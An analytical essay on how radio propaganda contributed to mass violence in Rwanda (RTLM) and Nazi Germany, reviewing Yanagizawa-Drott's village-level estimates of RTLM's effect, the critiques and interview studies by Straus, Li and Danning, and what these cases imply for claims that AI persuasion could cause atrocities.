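# Broadcast propaganda and mass atrocity: what radio did in Rwanda and Nazi Germany, and whether AI could do the same

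## Why are Rwandan and Nazi radio cited as proof that persuasion can kill?

People who argue that persuasion can contribute to mass atrocity (large-scale, deliberate violence against civilians, including genocide) usually cite radio in Rwanda and Nazi Germany. Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), a Hutu extremist station, broadcast in Rwanda from July 1993 to July 1994. During its last months on the air, soldiers, militias and ordinary civilians killed at least 500,000 members of the country's Tutsi minority, and RTLM's announcers encouraged the killing. Some sixty years earlier, the Nazi government had taken over Germany's national radio network and filled it with propaganda, some of it against Jews.

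### Rwanda

Hutu made up the great majority of Rwandans. Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, estimates that Tutsi were about 10 percent of the population in 1991, while Human Rights Watch (1995) estimates about 15 percent of some 7.2 million people in early 1994. Tutsi had once been the ruling elite, but Rwanda became a one-party state under Hutu control at independence from Belgium in 1962. Repeated violence drove hundreds of thousands of Tutsi into neighbouring countries. In October 1990, the Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF), an army drawn mainly from the second generation of these refugees, invaded from Uganda with about four thousand trained troops. The civil war that followed paused in August 1993, when the RPF and President Juvénal Habyarimana signed a peace agreement that provided for a transitional government.

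According to Human Rights Watch's *Propaganda and Practice*, President Habyarimana and his advisers exaggerated the danger from the RPF during the war, hoping to win support, although the authorities knew that early losses had left it with less than half the strength of the Rwandan army. Until 1992 they could use the state station, Radio Rwanda. In March of that year it broadcast a false warning that Tutsi were about to murder Hutu leaders in the Bugesera region, and Hutu massacred Tutsi there. A coalition government took office the next month, and its opposition parties insisted on a change at the station. Ferdinand Nahimana, the historian who had supervised Radio Rwanda, lost his post, and a new director moved it towards less partisan coverage.

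Hutu hardliners then set up their own station, RTLM, which they began planning in 1992 and incorporated in April 1993. Article 19's *Broadcasting Genocide* dates the station from 8 July, though Human Rights Watch puts the first broadcasts in August. RTLM was private in name only. Its founders included two government ministers, a son-in-law of the president, and the vice-president of the Interahamwe, the ruling party's militia. Nahimana played a leading part in running it. In the mornings, when Radio Rwanda was off the air, RTLM used the national station's frequencies, which encouraged listeners to think they were the same station.

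Much of RTLM's early appeal had little to do with politics. The station played lively music, and its announcers joked and invited listeners to phone in with requests, news and gossip, which they didn't check. The director of Radio Rwanda at the time, quoted by Human Rights Watch, compared the broadcasts to friends talking over beer in a bar, where nobody has to tell the truth. According to Yanagizawa-Drott, RTLM quickly became the most popular station in the country, and listeners trusted its news more than Radio Rwanda's.

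On 6 April 1994 attackers shot down the president's jet. Within days extremists seized control of the government and began a campaign against the Tutsi. Human Rights Watch reported the following January that they had planned it for months. RTLM became in effect the new government's voice. Its announcers called Tutsi *inyenzi*, cockroaches, presented killing them as self-defence, and made it clear that nobody would be held accountable for taking part. Militias put up roadblocks and organised massacres, and large numbers of civilians joined in, mostly with machetes and clubs. Travel became difficult, and radio was now most people's only source of news.

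The genocide ended in July, when the RPF defeated the army and the militias. Human Rights Watch reached a minimum death toll partly by subtracting about 150,000 survivors from an estimated 657,000 Tutsi before the genocide. That leaves 507,000 dead, or roughly 77 percent of the Tutsi population. Other estimates of all those killed run as high as a million.

In 2003 the United Nations tribunal for Rwanda convicted two of RTLM's founders and a newspaper editor of inciting genocide. The verdict linked the Rwandan and Nazi cases in law. The political scientist Straus points out in *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects* that no international court had done anything comparable since the Nuremberg judges convicted Julius Streicher, publisher of the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer*.

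### Germany

In 1923 and 1924, Germany's state postal company and private investors created nine regional radio broadcasters, which mostly offered concerts, plays, lectures and weather reports. *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) describes how political content changed after that. A 1926 regulation kept party politics off the air. In 1929 the government of the Weimar Republic, Germany's democracy since 1919, began using radio to defend itself, and gave the Nazis almost no airtime. In the second half of 1932 it centralised the regional companies under the Ministry of the Interior.

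Adolf Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933 and inherited a radio network that his predecessors had already brought under firm state control. He had never spoken on the radio before, but he did so sixteen times in the five weeks before the election of March 1933. His government then dismissed station employees it considered unreliable and prosecuted people who listened to foreign broadcasts, and by the autumn its control was complete.

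The Nazi regime also wanted a larger audience. In *The Radio as the Eighth Great Power*, a speech at a radio exhibition in August 1933, propaganda minister Joseph Goebbels (1933) promoted a cheap set called the People's Receiver and announced the aim of doubling the number of listeners. German History Intersections' *Radio* notes that even the least expensive version cost 76 Reichsmark, a considerable sum for a poor household. Ownership still rose quickly, from a third of German households in 1934 to 65 percent by 1938.

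Propaganda against Jews came over this network in waves. On 1 April 1933 the Nazis used it to call for a boycott of Jewish businesses. Anti-Semitic broadcasts were fairly rare for the next two years, became prominent in September 1935 with the announcement of a new race law, and then receded. In November 1938, after a Jewish refugee shot a German diplomat, the official news agency was told to spread a story of Jewish conspiracy. The pogroms of the Night of Broken Glass took place that month. From 1939 this story was a constant theme. During the war, persecution turned into the Holocaust, in which Nazi Germany and its collaborators murdered about six million Jews.

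The German evidence therefore differs in kind from the Rwandan evidence. Adena and colleagues measure votes, party membership, anti-Semitic letters to *Der Stürmer*, pogroms, and deportations before 1942, many of which followed denunciations by ordinary Germans. Their data don't cover the mass murder that came afterwards, most of it in occupied eastern Europe. The German data can be used to test whether radio won support for a violent regime and encouraged hostility to its victims, but only the Rwandan data include a direct count of people the courts prosecuted for taking part in the killing.

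### The popular claim

Straus has collected soldiers', journalists' and historians' statements about RTLM, most of them emphatic. Roméo Dallaire, who commanded the United Nations force in Rwanda, wrote that radio there "was akin to the voice of God" and that many Rwandans would respond if it called for violence. The writer Samantha Power described killers with a machete in one hand and a transistor radio in the other. The station's most common nickname is "radio machete", which describes the broadcasts themselves as a weapon.

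These statements contain two ideas of how radio worked. The first is that the broadcasts filled listeners with hatred and fear of Tutsi until they were willing to kill. The second is that radio was the voice of authority, and people did what it ordered. Dallaire's remark fits the second, because he thought listeners would act because they believed they had official sanction, which they could believe without coming to hate anyone. Straus complains that hardly anybody had tested either idea against evidence on who heard the broadcasts, when, and what they did next. He also thinks the strongest claims imply that radio had a power over its audience that decades of research on political communication have failed to find elsewhere.

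Goebbels, who ran Nazi propaganda, made the boldest claim about German radio when he said in an August 1933 speech that the Nazis could not have taken power, or used it as they had, "without the radio and the airplane". The claim made his own department look more important, and it is hard to reconcile with the election results. The Nazi Party won 37.3 percent of the vote in July 1932, after a campaign in which its representatives had spoken on the radio three times. Some historians accept Goebbels's estimate of his own work, but at least one, whom Adena and colleagues quote, thinks his boasts misled later scholars. Dallaire is a better witness because he had nothing similar to gain, but he could describe only what happened around him, and the clearest cases of a broadcast followed by an attack come from in and around Rwanda's capital.

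### The argument in four steps

Those who draw a lesson for artificial intelligence from these histories rely, usually without spelling it out, on an argument of this form:

1. The broadcasts caused killing.
2. They did so by persuading listeners.
3. They did so under conditions that one can identify, such as a government that backs the violence or a population with no other source of news.
4. AI systems can supply those conditions.

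Someone can accept that RTLM increased the number of killers and still doubt that it did so by persuasion. Suppose that listeners took part mainly because they learned from the broadcasts that the army and the militias would protect those who joined in and punish those who refused. The broadcasts would then have worked because armed groups stood behind them, and a more eloquent speaker without that backing could not have had the same effect. Someone can also accept that persuasion led to killing in Rwanda and still doubt that AI could do the same, if it turns out that only a state at war can create the conditions for it.

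Developers and regulators of AI systems disagree on whether persuasion can be a catastrophic risk, and their safety frameworks and laws treat it differently. Rwandan and Nazi radio are the usual historical evidence that it can be, so anyone who cites them needs to know which of the four steps the two cases support.

### Terms

Attitude change is a shift in what a listener believes or wants, as when a Hutu farmer comes to think, after months of listening, that his Tutsi neighbours are plotting to kill him. A coordination signal is a message that changes behaviour by telling people what others, or the authorities, will do. The same farmer may think no worse of his neighbours than before, but hear that the government wants them dead, that other men are already looting Tutsi houses, and that refusal will mark him as an accomplice of the enemy. He may then join in out of greed or fear.

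Researchers define persuasion differently. Adena and colleagues separate persuasion, which changes people's views, from coordination, which signals that certain acts will go unpunished. Yanagizawa-Drott uses "persuasion" more broadly, for anything in a broadcast that convinces a listener to prefer taking part, including news that the government would not punish killers. His "persuasion effect" therefore does not mean that RTLM made people hate. A single slogan could also work in both ways. "Kill or be killed" was both a claim about what Tutsi intended and a threat to any Hutu who held back.

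Radio coverage is the share of a place where a station's signal is predicted to be strong enough to hear. Yanagizawa-Drott calculates it in squares of 90 by 90 metres, using the position and power of RTLM's transmitters and the terrain between them and each village. Listening also requires a receiver and the wish to switch it on. By 1934 the German signal reached areas that held about 70 percent of the population, but only a third of households owned a set. According to Human Rights Watch, about 29 percent of Rwandan households had a radio in 1991, and people without one listened in the local bar or heard the news from neighbours.

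No data exist on how many people in each Rwandan village listened to RTLM, so comparing villages by radio coverage measures the average effect on everyone within reach of the signal, including those who did not listen. If half the people within reach listened, and only they reacted, the effect on a listener would be twice the measured one. This correction does not work if listeners told others what they had heard.

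The strength of the first step of the argument also depends on whether radio caused an atrocity or added to it. Radio caused the atrocity if it would not otherwise have happened, and added to it if broadcasts drew in more killers or sped up the killing after others had started it. According to Human Rights Watch's *Leave None to Tell the Story*, a small elite chose genocide in order to keep power and used the resources and authority of the state to incite or force tens of thousands of people to kill. That elite did not need to be persuaded by radio, which it largely controlled. Yanagizawa-Drott's attribution of about 10 percent of participation to RTLM is therefore an estimate of how much the station added to the genocide.

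His method compares villages with good and bad radio reception. They all went through the same coup and war under the same government, so the comparison cancels out whatever they had in common. This prevents many errors, but if RTLM helped the extremists win control of the state, it raised the level of violence everywhere, including in villages that couldn't pick up the signal, and the comparison would miss that increase.

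## How much of the violence in Rwanda does the main study attribute to RTLM?

Yanagizawa-Drott attributes about 51,000 of the roughly 510,000 prosecutions for violence in the genocide, or 9.9 percent, to RTLM. The figure includes both the additional people who took part in villages that could receive the station and the additional people who joined militia attacks in the villages around them. He estimated each effect separately, then calculated how many people would have taken part if nobody had been able to receive RTLM.

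### Counting participants

No reliable count of deaths exists for each Rwandan village, so he counts the people prosecuted in the gacaca courts, which Rwanda set up in 2001 to try hundreds of thousands of genocide suspects. Legal Category 1 covers planners, organisers and instigators, along with leaders in the army, the parties, the churches and the militias. He calls these cases, about 77,000 in all, militia violence because the suspects in a village were usually members of a local militia such as the Interahamwe. Category 2 covers people outside the armed groups who killed, wounded or attacked someone, or who helped others to do so. He calls these cases, about 433,000 in all, individual violence.

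The word "individual" is a little misleading, because the two categories separate people by whether they belonged to an armed group, which is little indication of whether they acted alone. Civilians and militiamen often attacked together, and Straus found that the average group of attackers had 116 members.

The villages in Yanagizawa-Drott's study are administrative sectors, of which Rwanda had 1,513. Their median area was 10.6 square kilometres, according to the 2009 draft of his paper. He could match court records to the 1991 census for only 1,065 villages, because spellings differ between the two sources and some communes, the next unit up, contain several villages with the same name. The average village in this sample had 4,850 inhabitants in 1991, including children, and 389 prosecutions, or about eight for every hundred inhabitants. Of those prosecutions, 59 were for militia violence.

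### Why hills allow a fair comparison

RTLM had a 1,000-watt transmitter on Mount Muhe, in the north-west, and a 100-watt transmitter in the capital, Kigali. The north-west was the political base of leading Hutu hardliners, who probably chose the Mount Muhe site to reach as many Hutu as possible. Fewer Tutsi lived there, so there were fewer people to attack, and the RPF, advancing from the north, stopped the killing there sooner. Yanagizawa-Drott therefore expects a simple comparison of villages near Mount Muhe with villages far from it to understate the harm RTLM did.

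His solution depends on the terrain. A radio signal weakens with the square of the distance and is blocked by hills, so a village's reception depends on its distance from the transmitter, its altitude, how rugged it is, and whether a hill stands in between. Distance and altitude could also affect violence for other reasons. A high, remote village might be poorer, for example, or harder for a militia to reach. He therefore holds constant each village's distance from the nearest transmitter, its average altitude, the variation in its altitude, and its latitude and longitude. He also compares villages only with others in the same commune. The sample has 128 communes, so each village has about seven others to be compared with.

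Two villages in one commune may be equally far from Mount Muhe, equally high and equally rugged, but a ridge some kilometres away may block the signal to only one of them. Economists call such variation in coverage close to random because the position of the ridge has no obvious connection with how Hutu in either village felt about their Tutsi neighbours, or with how well the local militia was organised. If the village with reception has more killers, RTLM is therefore the likely reason.

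The comparison makes the estimates less precise. Distance from the transmitter on its own accounts for 44 percent of the variation in coverage, and a village's commune accounts for 72 percent. Holding both constant removes most of the differences in reception between villages, so the estimates depend only on the differences that remain.

He tests whether this remaining variation is unrelated to other differences between villages. Among villages that are alike in the ways described above, those with better RTLM reception did not differ significantly in population, population density, the direction in which they slope, or distance from towns, roads and the border. But he could not check whether a village behind a ridge had as many Tutsi as its neighbours, because the census data he used give ethnicity, schooling and wealth only for communes. The number of Tutsi matters more than most other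 characteristics because it limits how many people there were to attack. Nothing in the data suggests that this number varied with the position of the ridges, but he has to assume that it didn't.

### The effect within a village

He estimates the direct effect, the change in violence that a village's own coverage caused, with this equation:

log(*h*) = *β* × *r* + controls + commune effect + error

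Here *h* is the number of people prosecuted in a village, and *r* is the share of the village's area with RTLM reception, from 0 to 1. The coefficient *β* is the effect of reception, which he wants to estimate. Because he takes the logarithm of prosecutions, *β* measures a proportional change. If *β* is 0.5, a village with full coverage has *e*^0.5, or about 1.65, times as many prosecutions as an otherwise similar village with no coverage. He adds one to every village's count because twenty villages had no prosecutions and zero has no logarithm.

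He runs the equation three times for each kind of violence, with more controls each time. The ranges below cover all three estimates. One standard deviation in coverage, a measure of how much villages typically differ, is 22.5 percentage points.

| Prosecutions | Coefficient | Increase, no coverage to full coverage | Increase per standard deviation | Significance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All violence | 0.484 to 0.526 | 62 to 69% | 12 to 13% | 5% |
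| Militia violence | 0.544 to 0.582 | 72 to 79% | 13 to 14% | 5% or 1% |
| Individual violence | 0.418 to 0.465 | 52 to 59% | 10 to 11% | 10% |

The increase of 62 to 69 percent is easy to misread because hardly any villages had full coverage. In *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, Danning (2018) objects that coverage is not the same as listening, and also finds in the same data that the median village had reception in only 10 percent of its area. About a fifth of villages had none, and only 104 of the 1,065 had reception in half their area or more. The increase of 12 to 13 percent per standard deviation of coverage better reflects how much coverage actually varied between villages.

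The estimates are also imprecise. With all the controls included, the coefficient for total violence is 0.484, with a standard error of 0.235. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.94, so full coverage could have raised prosecutions by as little as 2 percent or by more than 150 percent. The data support the claim that RTLM increased participation much more strongly than they support any particular estimate of the increase.

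The evidence is weakest for individual violence, where the estimate is significant only at the 10 percent level. If RTLM had no effect on ordinary civilians, chance alone would still produce an estimate this far from zero in 5 to 10 percent of samples. Most economists would call that suggestive evidence. The evidence for militia violence is stronger, but the two estimates are too close for Yanagizawa-Drott to say with confidence that RTLM affected militias more than civilians.

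The equation assumes that each additional bit of coverage has the same proportional effect. When Yanagizawa-Drott drops this assumption and estimates the effect separately at different levels of coverage, militia violence doesn't rise at all between no coverage and low coverage, then rises sharply above a critical level. Individual violence has no such threshold, and if anything the effect levels off as coverage grows. One would expect a threshold if men joined a militia more readily when they knew that many others nearby had heard the same message, and in a 2012 draft he took his results as evidence that radio worked partly by coordinating people. But the margins of error at each level of coverage are wide, and he warns against reading much into the exact shape of the relationship.

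### The effect on neighbouring villages

Militias moved around, so RTLM could increase violence even in a village with no reception if the broadcasts helped a militia grow nearby. To measure this spillover, Yanagizawa-Drott calculates the share of people with coverage in other villages within 10 kilometres and in those 10 to 20 kilometres away, and adds both shares to the equation.

RTLM coverage within 10 kilometres of a village had a large effect on militia violence. The coefficient is 2.18, or 2.04 when the regression also includes the village's own coverage. A one-standard-deviation increase in nearby coverage (18 percentage points) raised militia prosecutions by about 48 percent. Coverage between 10 and 20 kilometres away made no detectable difference.

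Per person exposed, RTLM's effect on a neighbouring village was about a fifth of its effect at home. The coefficient of 2.04 for nearby coverage is four times the direct effect of 0.505 in the same equation, but a given rise in nearby coverage exposed twenty times as many people, since about 96,600 lived within 10 kilometres of the average village.

He finds no clear spillover for individual violence. The estimates are positive but small compared with their standard errors, so the true effect could be zero or fairly large. Since only militia violence clearly spread, nearby coverage raised the militias' share of all prosecutions. That could have made the violence deadlier, because militias generally had better weapons than civilians.

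Interviews with killers suggest how the militia violence spread. One man told the journalist Jean Hatzfeld that Interahamwe reinforcements came by motor vehicle from the surrounding area to lead the bigger operations, and another said the enthusiasm of these outsiders was the hardest pressure he and his companions faced. Yanagizawa-Drott concludes that broadcasts probably won over some militia leaders, who then recruited in neighbouring villages, though news of the broadcasts may also have spread by word of mouth. Danning raises the simpler possibility that some militiamen listened to RTLM at home and killed people in the next village. Because the gacaca courts tried people where they had committed their crimes, wherever they lived, these men would appear in the data as spillovers even if they had recruited nobody there.

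### Testing the estimates

Villages with good RTLM reception might have had good radio reception in general, in which case the content of the broadcasts might not matter. To test this, Yanagizawa-Drott repeats the analysis with Radio Rwanda, which broadcast from eight transmitters and reached 86 percent of the average village. It was far less extreme than RTLM, and power struggles kept it largely inactive in the first weeks of the genocide. After the genocide it was the only station in the country and the main outlet of the new, Tutsi-led government, which could have used it to encourage witnesses to come forward. If better radio reception led to more prosecutions for that reason, prosecutions should also rise with Radio Rwanda's coverage.

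He finds no significant effect of Radio Rwanda on any kind of violence. With both stations in the same equation, RTLM's coefficient for total violence is 0.560 and Radio Rwanda's is −0.004, but the margin of error around Radio Rwanda's estimate is wide enough to include an effect almost as large as RTLM's. The test is more convincing for militia violence, where Radio Rwanda's coefficient is −0.403 and the top of its 95 percent confidence interval, about 0.27, is less than half RTLM's coefficient of 0.669.

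Human Rights Watch reported that RTLM used Radio Rwanda's frequencies in the mornings. If RTLM also used the state station's transmitters, people in many villages that the study counts as out of range could have heard part of its programme. The difference in violence between villages with and without coverage would then understate RTLM's effect.

Court records are another possible source of error, because prosecutions may not match the crimes committed. If RTLM led to more killing in a village, fewer Tutsi survived there to testify, and the courts may have missed more of the killers. This would make the station's effect look smaller than it was. The effect would look too large only if people in villages with good RTLM reception were more willing to accuse others years later. RTLM can't have encouraged those accusations directly, because it had been off the air since July 1994.

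He also checks the result against evidence that doesn't come from courts. A national household survey in 1999 and 2000 covered about 2,400 households in 332 of the villages. Female heads of household reported how many children they had borne and how many had died. Women in villages with better RTLM reception had lost significantly more children, including adult children. The pattern appears only among households that already lived in the village in 1994, and mainly among sons, which fits with killers having especially targeted men and boys. The survey didn't record the year or cause of death, and it couldn't include families in which nobody survived. It is still valuable support because errors in the gacaca records can't explain its results.

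A further check concerns whether the spillovers are real. He predicts reception with software, and the predictions contain errors. Suppose the software wrongly predicts no coverage for a village but correctly predicts plenty for its neighbours. The neighbours' coverage then helps predict the village's true coverage, so the equation could attribute to the neighbours an effect that came from radios in the village itself.

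To estimate how large a false spillover effect prediction errors could create, he uses a validation study of the same prediction method, which implies that about 80 percent of the variation in predicted coverage reflects true differences. Errors of that size would make the true direct effect about 0.62 instead of 0.5, and would produce a false spillover coefficient of about 0.16. He finds a coefficient of 2.04, and the lower bound of its 95 percent confidence interval is 0.53, so prediction errors of the expected size can't account for the spillovers.

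He also says that if just 40 percent of the variation were real, the false coefficient would reach only 0.42, still outside the confidence interval. That figure is too low, because he keeps the true direct effect at 0.62. By his own formula, errors that large would mean a true direct effect of about 1.25, which would raise the false spillover coefficient to about 0.8, inside the interval. That is still well under half of the 2.04 he finds, and he has no evidence that the predictions are that inaccurate.

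His main results also hold when he leaves out each district in turn or drops the most violent 1 percent of villages. They are less robust when he uses the number of prosecutions instead of its logarithm, because a few very violent villages then affect the results much more.

### Education and the size of the Tutsi minority

RTLM had less effect where more Hutu had been to school. Yanagizawa-Drott thought the opposite was possible, because schools under Hutu governments taught a history full of ethnic stereotypes, which might have prepared pupils to believe the station. But education also enabled people to read newspapers. At least thirty independent papers existed by 1994, though relatively low literacy limited their readership in the countryside.

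Yanagizawa-Drott measures education as the share of Hutu household heads in a commune with some primary schooling, which averaged 58 percent. He describes the effect of full coverage on total violence as about 50 percent weaker where that share was one standard deviation, or six percentage points, higher. His coefficients suggest an even bigger difference, with six more points of schooling lowering *β* by at least 0.5, roughly the whole average effect. This agrees with his 2009 draft, in which he reports no effect of RTLM in the most literate third of villages and large effects in the least literate third.

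This finding deserves less confidence than the main result. It is significant at the 5 percent level in the simplest version, but only at the 10 percent level once he adds more controls. The hills made reception close to random, but not schooling, so communes with more schools may have differed from others in many ways that weakened the propaganda. He controls for wealth, using the share of Hutu homes with a cement floor, but can't control for every such difference.

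RTLM also had less effect on individual violence where Tutsi were a larger part of the population. Its effect on militia violence didn't shrink in those places, as it should have if the reason were simply that they had fewer Hutu listeners to influence. Yanagizawa-Drott suggests that ordinary civilians thought it riskier to attack a larger minority. If he is right, propaganda of this kind is most dangerous to small groups that can't defend themselves.

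### From villages to the whole country

To estimate the station's total effect, he uses the equations to predict how many people the courts would have prosecuted in each village if RTLM coverage had been zero everywhere. He sums across the villages in the sample and scales the result to the whole country. Since the coefficients are uncertain, he repeats the calculation 500 times, each time drawing new values from their estimated range, and reports the average. The results below are rounded to the nearest hundred.

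| Prosecutions | Actual | Estimated without RTLM | Attributed to RTLM | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Militia violence | 77,300 | 54,800 | 22,400 | 29.0% |
| Individual violence | 432,600 | 404,200 | 28,300 | 6.5% |
| All violence | 509,800 | 459,100 | 50,700 | 9.9% |

The overall share is much closer to the 6.5 percent for individual cases than to the 29.0 percent for militia cases because individual cases make up 85 percent of all prosecutions. The 6.5 percent is much smaller than the 52 to 59 percent increase under full coverage because the signal reached less than a fifth of the average village. Most of the effect on militias comes from spillovers, which add roughly 16,500 cases to the about 6,000, or 7.7 percent, that RTLM accounts for without them.

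The estimate of 51,000 people is imprecise. The simulated totals have a standard deviation of about 21,000, so a 95 percent range would run from roughly 9,000 to 93,000 people, or from 2 to 18 percent of all prosecutions. More than half of the 51,000 are individual cases, which depend on the coefficient that is significant only at the 10 percent level. Using only the militia results would lower the number attributed to RTLM to 22,400 people, or 4.4 percent of everyone the courts prosecuted.

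The estimated share changed little across versions of the paper, from about 9 percent in 2009 to about 10 percent in 2012 and 2014. This is some evidence that it doesn't depend on one particular choice of method, though all the versions use the same kind of data and the same hills.

### Why the number of deaths is less certain

Yanagizawa-Drott estimates that RTLM caused about 50,000 deaths by applying the 10 percent share to the minimum death toll of 500,000. This assumes that deaths rose in proportion to the number of people prosecuted. He calls that assumption speculative and has no village data on deaths to test it.

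The true number of deaths attributable to RTLM could be higher than the estimated 50,000, because RTLM had a greater proportional effect on militias than on civilians, and militias probably did most of the killing although they were a small minority of the killers. The number could also be lower. When more than a hundred people surround a church or search a marsh, one more attacker may not add a victim, because the others would have found and killed the same people. Many of those whom RTLM drew in may have joined massacres that would have happened without them. These possibilities don't affect the estimate of 51,000 participants.

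### What would have happened without the station

The calculation removes RTLM and leaves everything else in Rwanda unchanged. Yanagizawa-Drott acknowledges that this ignores how politicians might have responded to losing the station. The extremists who controlled the government in April 1994 could have put the same announcers on Radio Rwanda, whose signal covered far more of the country, or relied more heavily on local officials and militia leaders to spread their orders. Either response would have replaced some of the participation that RTLM produced, so removing the station might have kept fewer than 51,000 people out of the violence.

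This matters for the policy lesson he draws. During the genocide Dallaire, the United Nations commander, asked for someone to jam RTLM's signal. The United States Department of Defense estimated that this would cost about 4 million dollars, and American officials decided against it. Opponents of jamming argued that it would violate Rwanda's sovereignty and the freedom of the press. Yanagizawa-Drott replies that leaving the station on the air did great harm to people, and that governments should weigh such harm in similar cases. However, his estimate doesn't measure what jamming would have achieved, because RTLM had already been broadcasting for nine months by April 1994 and jamming could have stopped only the programmes still to come.

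## Why do other studies of the genocide give radio a smaller part?

Researchers who interviewed the killers mostly conclude that neighbours, local officials or armed groups drew them into the violence, and that radio mattered much less. Danning therefore calls Yanagizawa-Drott's result a bit of an outlier. But the interviewers wanted to know what started the killing and why most of the killers joined in, whereas Yanagizawa-Drott estimated how many additional people took part because of one station, RTLM. RTLM could have added tens of thousands of participants even if it started the violence almost nowhere and recruited only a small minority of the killers.

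### What the killers said

In 2002 Straus surveyed 210 perpetrators, chosen at random in 15 prisons around Rwanda. All had confessed and been sentenced. None named radio as the most important reason they had taken part, or as the main reason for the genocide. They spoke of pressure from other Hutu, obedience, fear of the war, revenge, the chance to loot or take land, and private quarrels. When Straus asked directly whether radio had led them to take part in attacks, about 85 percent of the 176 who answered said no and 15 percent said yes.

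Most described face-to-face recruitment. Local notables and violent young men formed the core group of killers in each community. They went from house to house enlisting other Hutu men, and also recruited in markets, in bars and at meetings that officials had called. The new recruits then hunted for Tutsi or stood guard at roadblocks.

Prisoners may lie about their motives, as Straus acknowledges. But they would probably exaggerate the influence of radio, to shift some of the blame to the announcers, and few of them did. A more serious limitation is that a survey picks up only the influences people noticed. A man recruited in a bar by a militia leader would truthfully say that radio had not led him to kill, even if the leader had formed the group because of what he heard on RTLM.

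The prisoners who said that radio had incited them were younger than the rest and more likely to have listened to RTLM. They had also committed more violence and had more often led the killing. Straus can't tell whether the broadcasts spurred on the most violent men or whether such men tuned in because they already agreed with the station. Some of those who denied that radio had moved them said the broadcasts were meant for the authorities.

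### When and where the killing began

If RTLM had set off the killing, violence should have begun first where people could hear the station. Straus tested this with estimates of when violence began in about two thirds of Rwanda's 145 communes. In some regions it began as soon as the president died, and in others two weeks or more later. Straus didn't know exactly how far the signal reached, so he tested four possible ranges.

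| Assumed range of RTLM | Expected pattern | Actual pattern |
|---|---|---|
| The whole country | Killing starts everywhere at once | Starting dates differ by two weeks or more |
| Kigali and its surroundings | Early start around the capital | Early, middling and late starts within range |
| Kigali, Mount Muhe and their surroundings | Early start in both areas | Mostly early starts within range, but many early starts outside it |
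| Kigali and the lower, flatter regions | Early start in the lowlands | Lowland starts at all dates, and early starts in the highest prefectures |

None of these clearly supports the popular account. The third range deserves the most attention because it comes from a radio technician's testimony to the United Nations tribunal and uses the same two transmitter sites as Yanagizawa-Drott. The killing mostly started early within this range, but it also started early in many places outside it, so RTLM can't have been necessary to start the killing. The station may still have sped up the killing where people could hear its broadcasts.

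According to Danning, the sociologist Hollie Nyseth Brehm similarly found in her 2014 dissertation that violence began earlier in communes with more RTLM coverage. Politics could explain this even if radio had no effect. Straus found that hardliners organised fastest where the dead president and his party had strong support, which was also the part of the country where the Mount Muhe transmitter stood.

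The tribunal's judgment lists about ten attacks that followed a broadcast naming the victim or the place. Straus points out that even if there were twenty times as many, 200 attacks would be a tiny part of a genocide that killed at least half a million people. However, this count covers only one way a broadcast could lead to violence. It would miss a listener who joined a militia after months of hearing that Tutsi were plotting against him.

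Straus also points out that most of the killing was over by mid-May, while most of the inflammatory broadcasts the tribunal cites from the genocide period date from 13 May or later, when the government was losing ground to the RPF. He searched 34 transcripts, about 35 hours of airtime, for calls to fight or kill, the word *inyenzi* and three other signs of incitement, and found them more often in the later period.

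This evidence is thin for the weeks that matter most, since only four of the transcripts come from the first month of the genocide and eleven have no date. Straus accepts that more extreme broadcasts from April may be lost. He limits his study to the genocide itself and leaves open how RTLM affected its audience in the nine months before April. Yanagizawa-Drott's comparison of villages includes any influence from those months, so his result could hold even if the April broadcasts were not especially extreme.

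### Neighbours and rumours

Danning reports that Charles Mironko interviewed 100 perpetrators and found that many had not listened to RTLM but had heard its messages from others. Mironko concluded that messages from the station and the government "alone did not cause them to kill". He also thought RTLM probably had far more influence in Kigali than in the countryside.

*Echoes of violence* (Li, 2004) describes how this retelling worked, based on three months in Rwanda in 2000 and interviews with about 30 prisoners who had pleaded guilty and about 60 farmers. One of them remembered a militiaman who spent his mornings on the roof of his shop with a radio to his ear, then climbed down and gathered people to tell them what he had heard. RTLM also employed a Belgian announcer who broadcast in French, and educated people and local mayors explained his programmes to those who couldn't understand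 them. People could embellish or misrepresent the news as they retold it. For example, a prominent Hutu extremist who took pity on some Tutsi children at a roadblock reportedly asked the militiaman there whether he listened to the radio, and told him that the French would stop sending arms if the killing of children went on.

Li argues that RTLM implicated its listeners in the genocide more than it manipulated them. Its announcers interviewed men at roadblocks, and one announcer told his audience that people who couldn't name RTLM's presenters evidently didn't like the station. Another announcer, Noël Hitimana, had been popular on Radio Rwanda for greeting villages and individual listeners by name. On RTLM he used the same friendly manner to threaten people. The station also became part of the daily routine of killing. A survivor told Li that local men, sometimes as many as 100, listened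 together outdoors and used the news to plan the next day.

Many of the people Li interviewed remembered comparing stations and doubting what they heard. Killers who knew that some of RTLM's news was false still arranged their days around its broadcasts, which is hard to explain if the station worked only by making people believe what it said. Li worked through interpreters six years after the genocide, and says he couldn't win the trust that such research ideally needs. His interviews can show ways in which radio mattered, but not how many people it affected.

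Two other researchers, whose work Danning summarises, explain participation mainly by social ties. In *Killing Neighbors* (2009), Fujii found that people's responses to the genocide depended mainly on relationships they had built through gossip, visits, shared beers and compulsory communal work. McDoom (2013) studied Category 2 participants in a single sector. They tended to come from neighbourhoods and households with many other participants, and he concluded that peer pressure was the main reason people joined in. In the surrounding commune, Maraba, killing began nearly two weeks after the president's death and one day after his successor visited, and most of the local Tutsi were dead within four days.

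Even Danning, who is sceptical about radio, warns against treating McDoom's findings as a refutation. Maraba had rather poor RTLM reception, so one would expect the killing to start late there if the station did speed it up. The neighbourhoods with many killers may also have had better reception.

### Does coverage measure listening?

Danning's main objection is that Yanagizawa-Drott measures where people could receive RTLM rather than who listened to it. Studies in Zambia and Kenya found that men took radios with them to the fields and that people listened together in bars, markets and shops. Danning thinks Rwandans had similar habits. Much of their farmland was on slopes, where reception is generally better than in the valleys, so even a village with a signal in only a small part of its area might have had many regular listeners. He compares two villages in Runyinya commune, one with coverage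 of about 5 percent and the other with 13 percent. If people in both spent their days working on high ground, they may have heard RTLM about equally often.

He may well be right, but that doesn't mean Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate is too high. Suppose that many people in villages without a signal heard the station elsewhere, so that villages differed only half as much in listening as in coverage. Listening would then have had twice the effect that the coverage figures imply. The national total would also be too low, because it includes no effect in villages where neither the inhabitants nor their neighbours had coverage.

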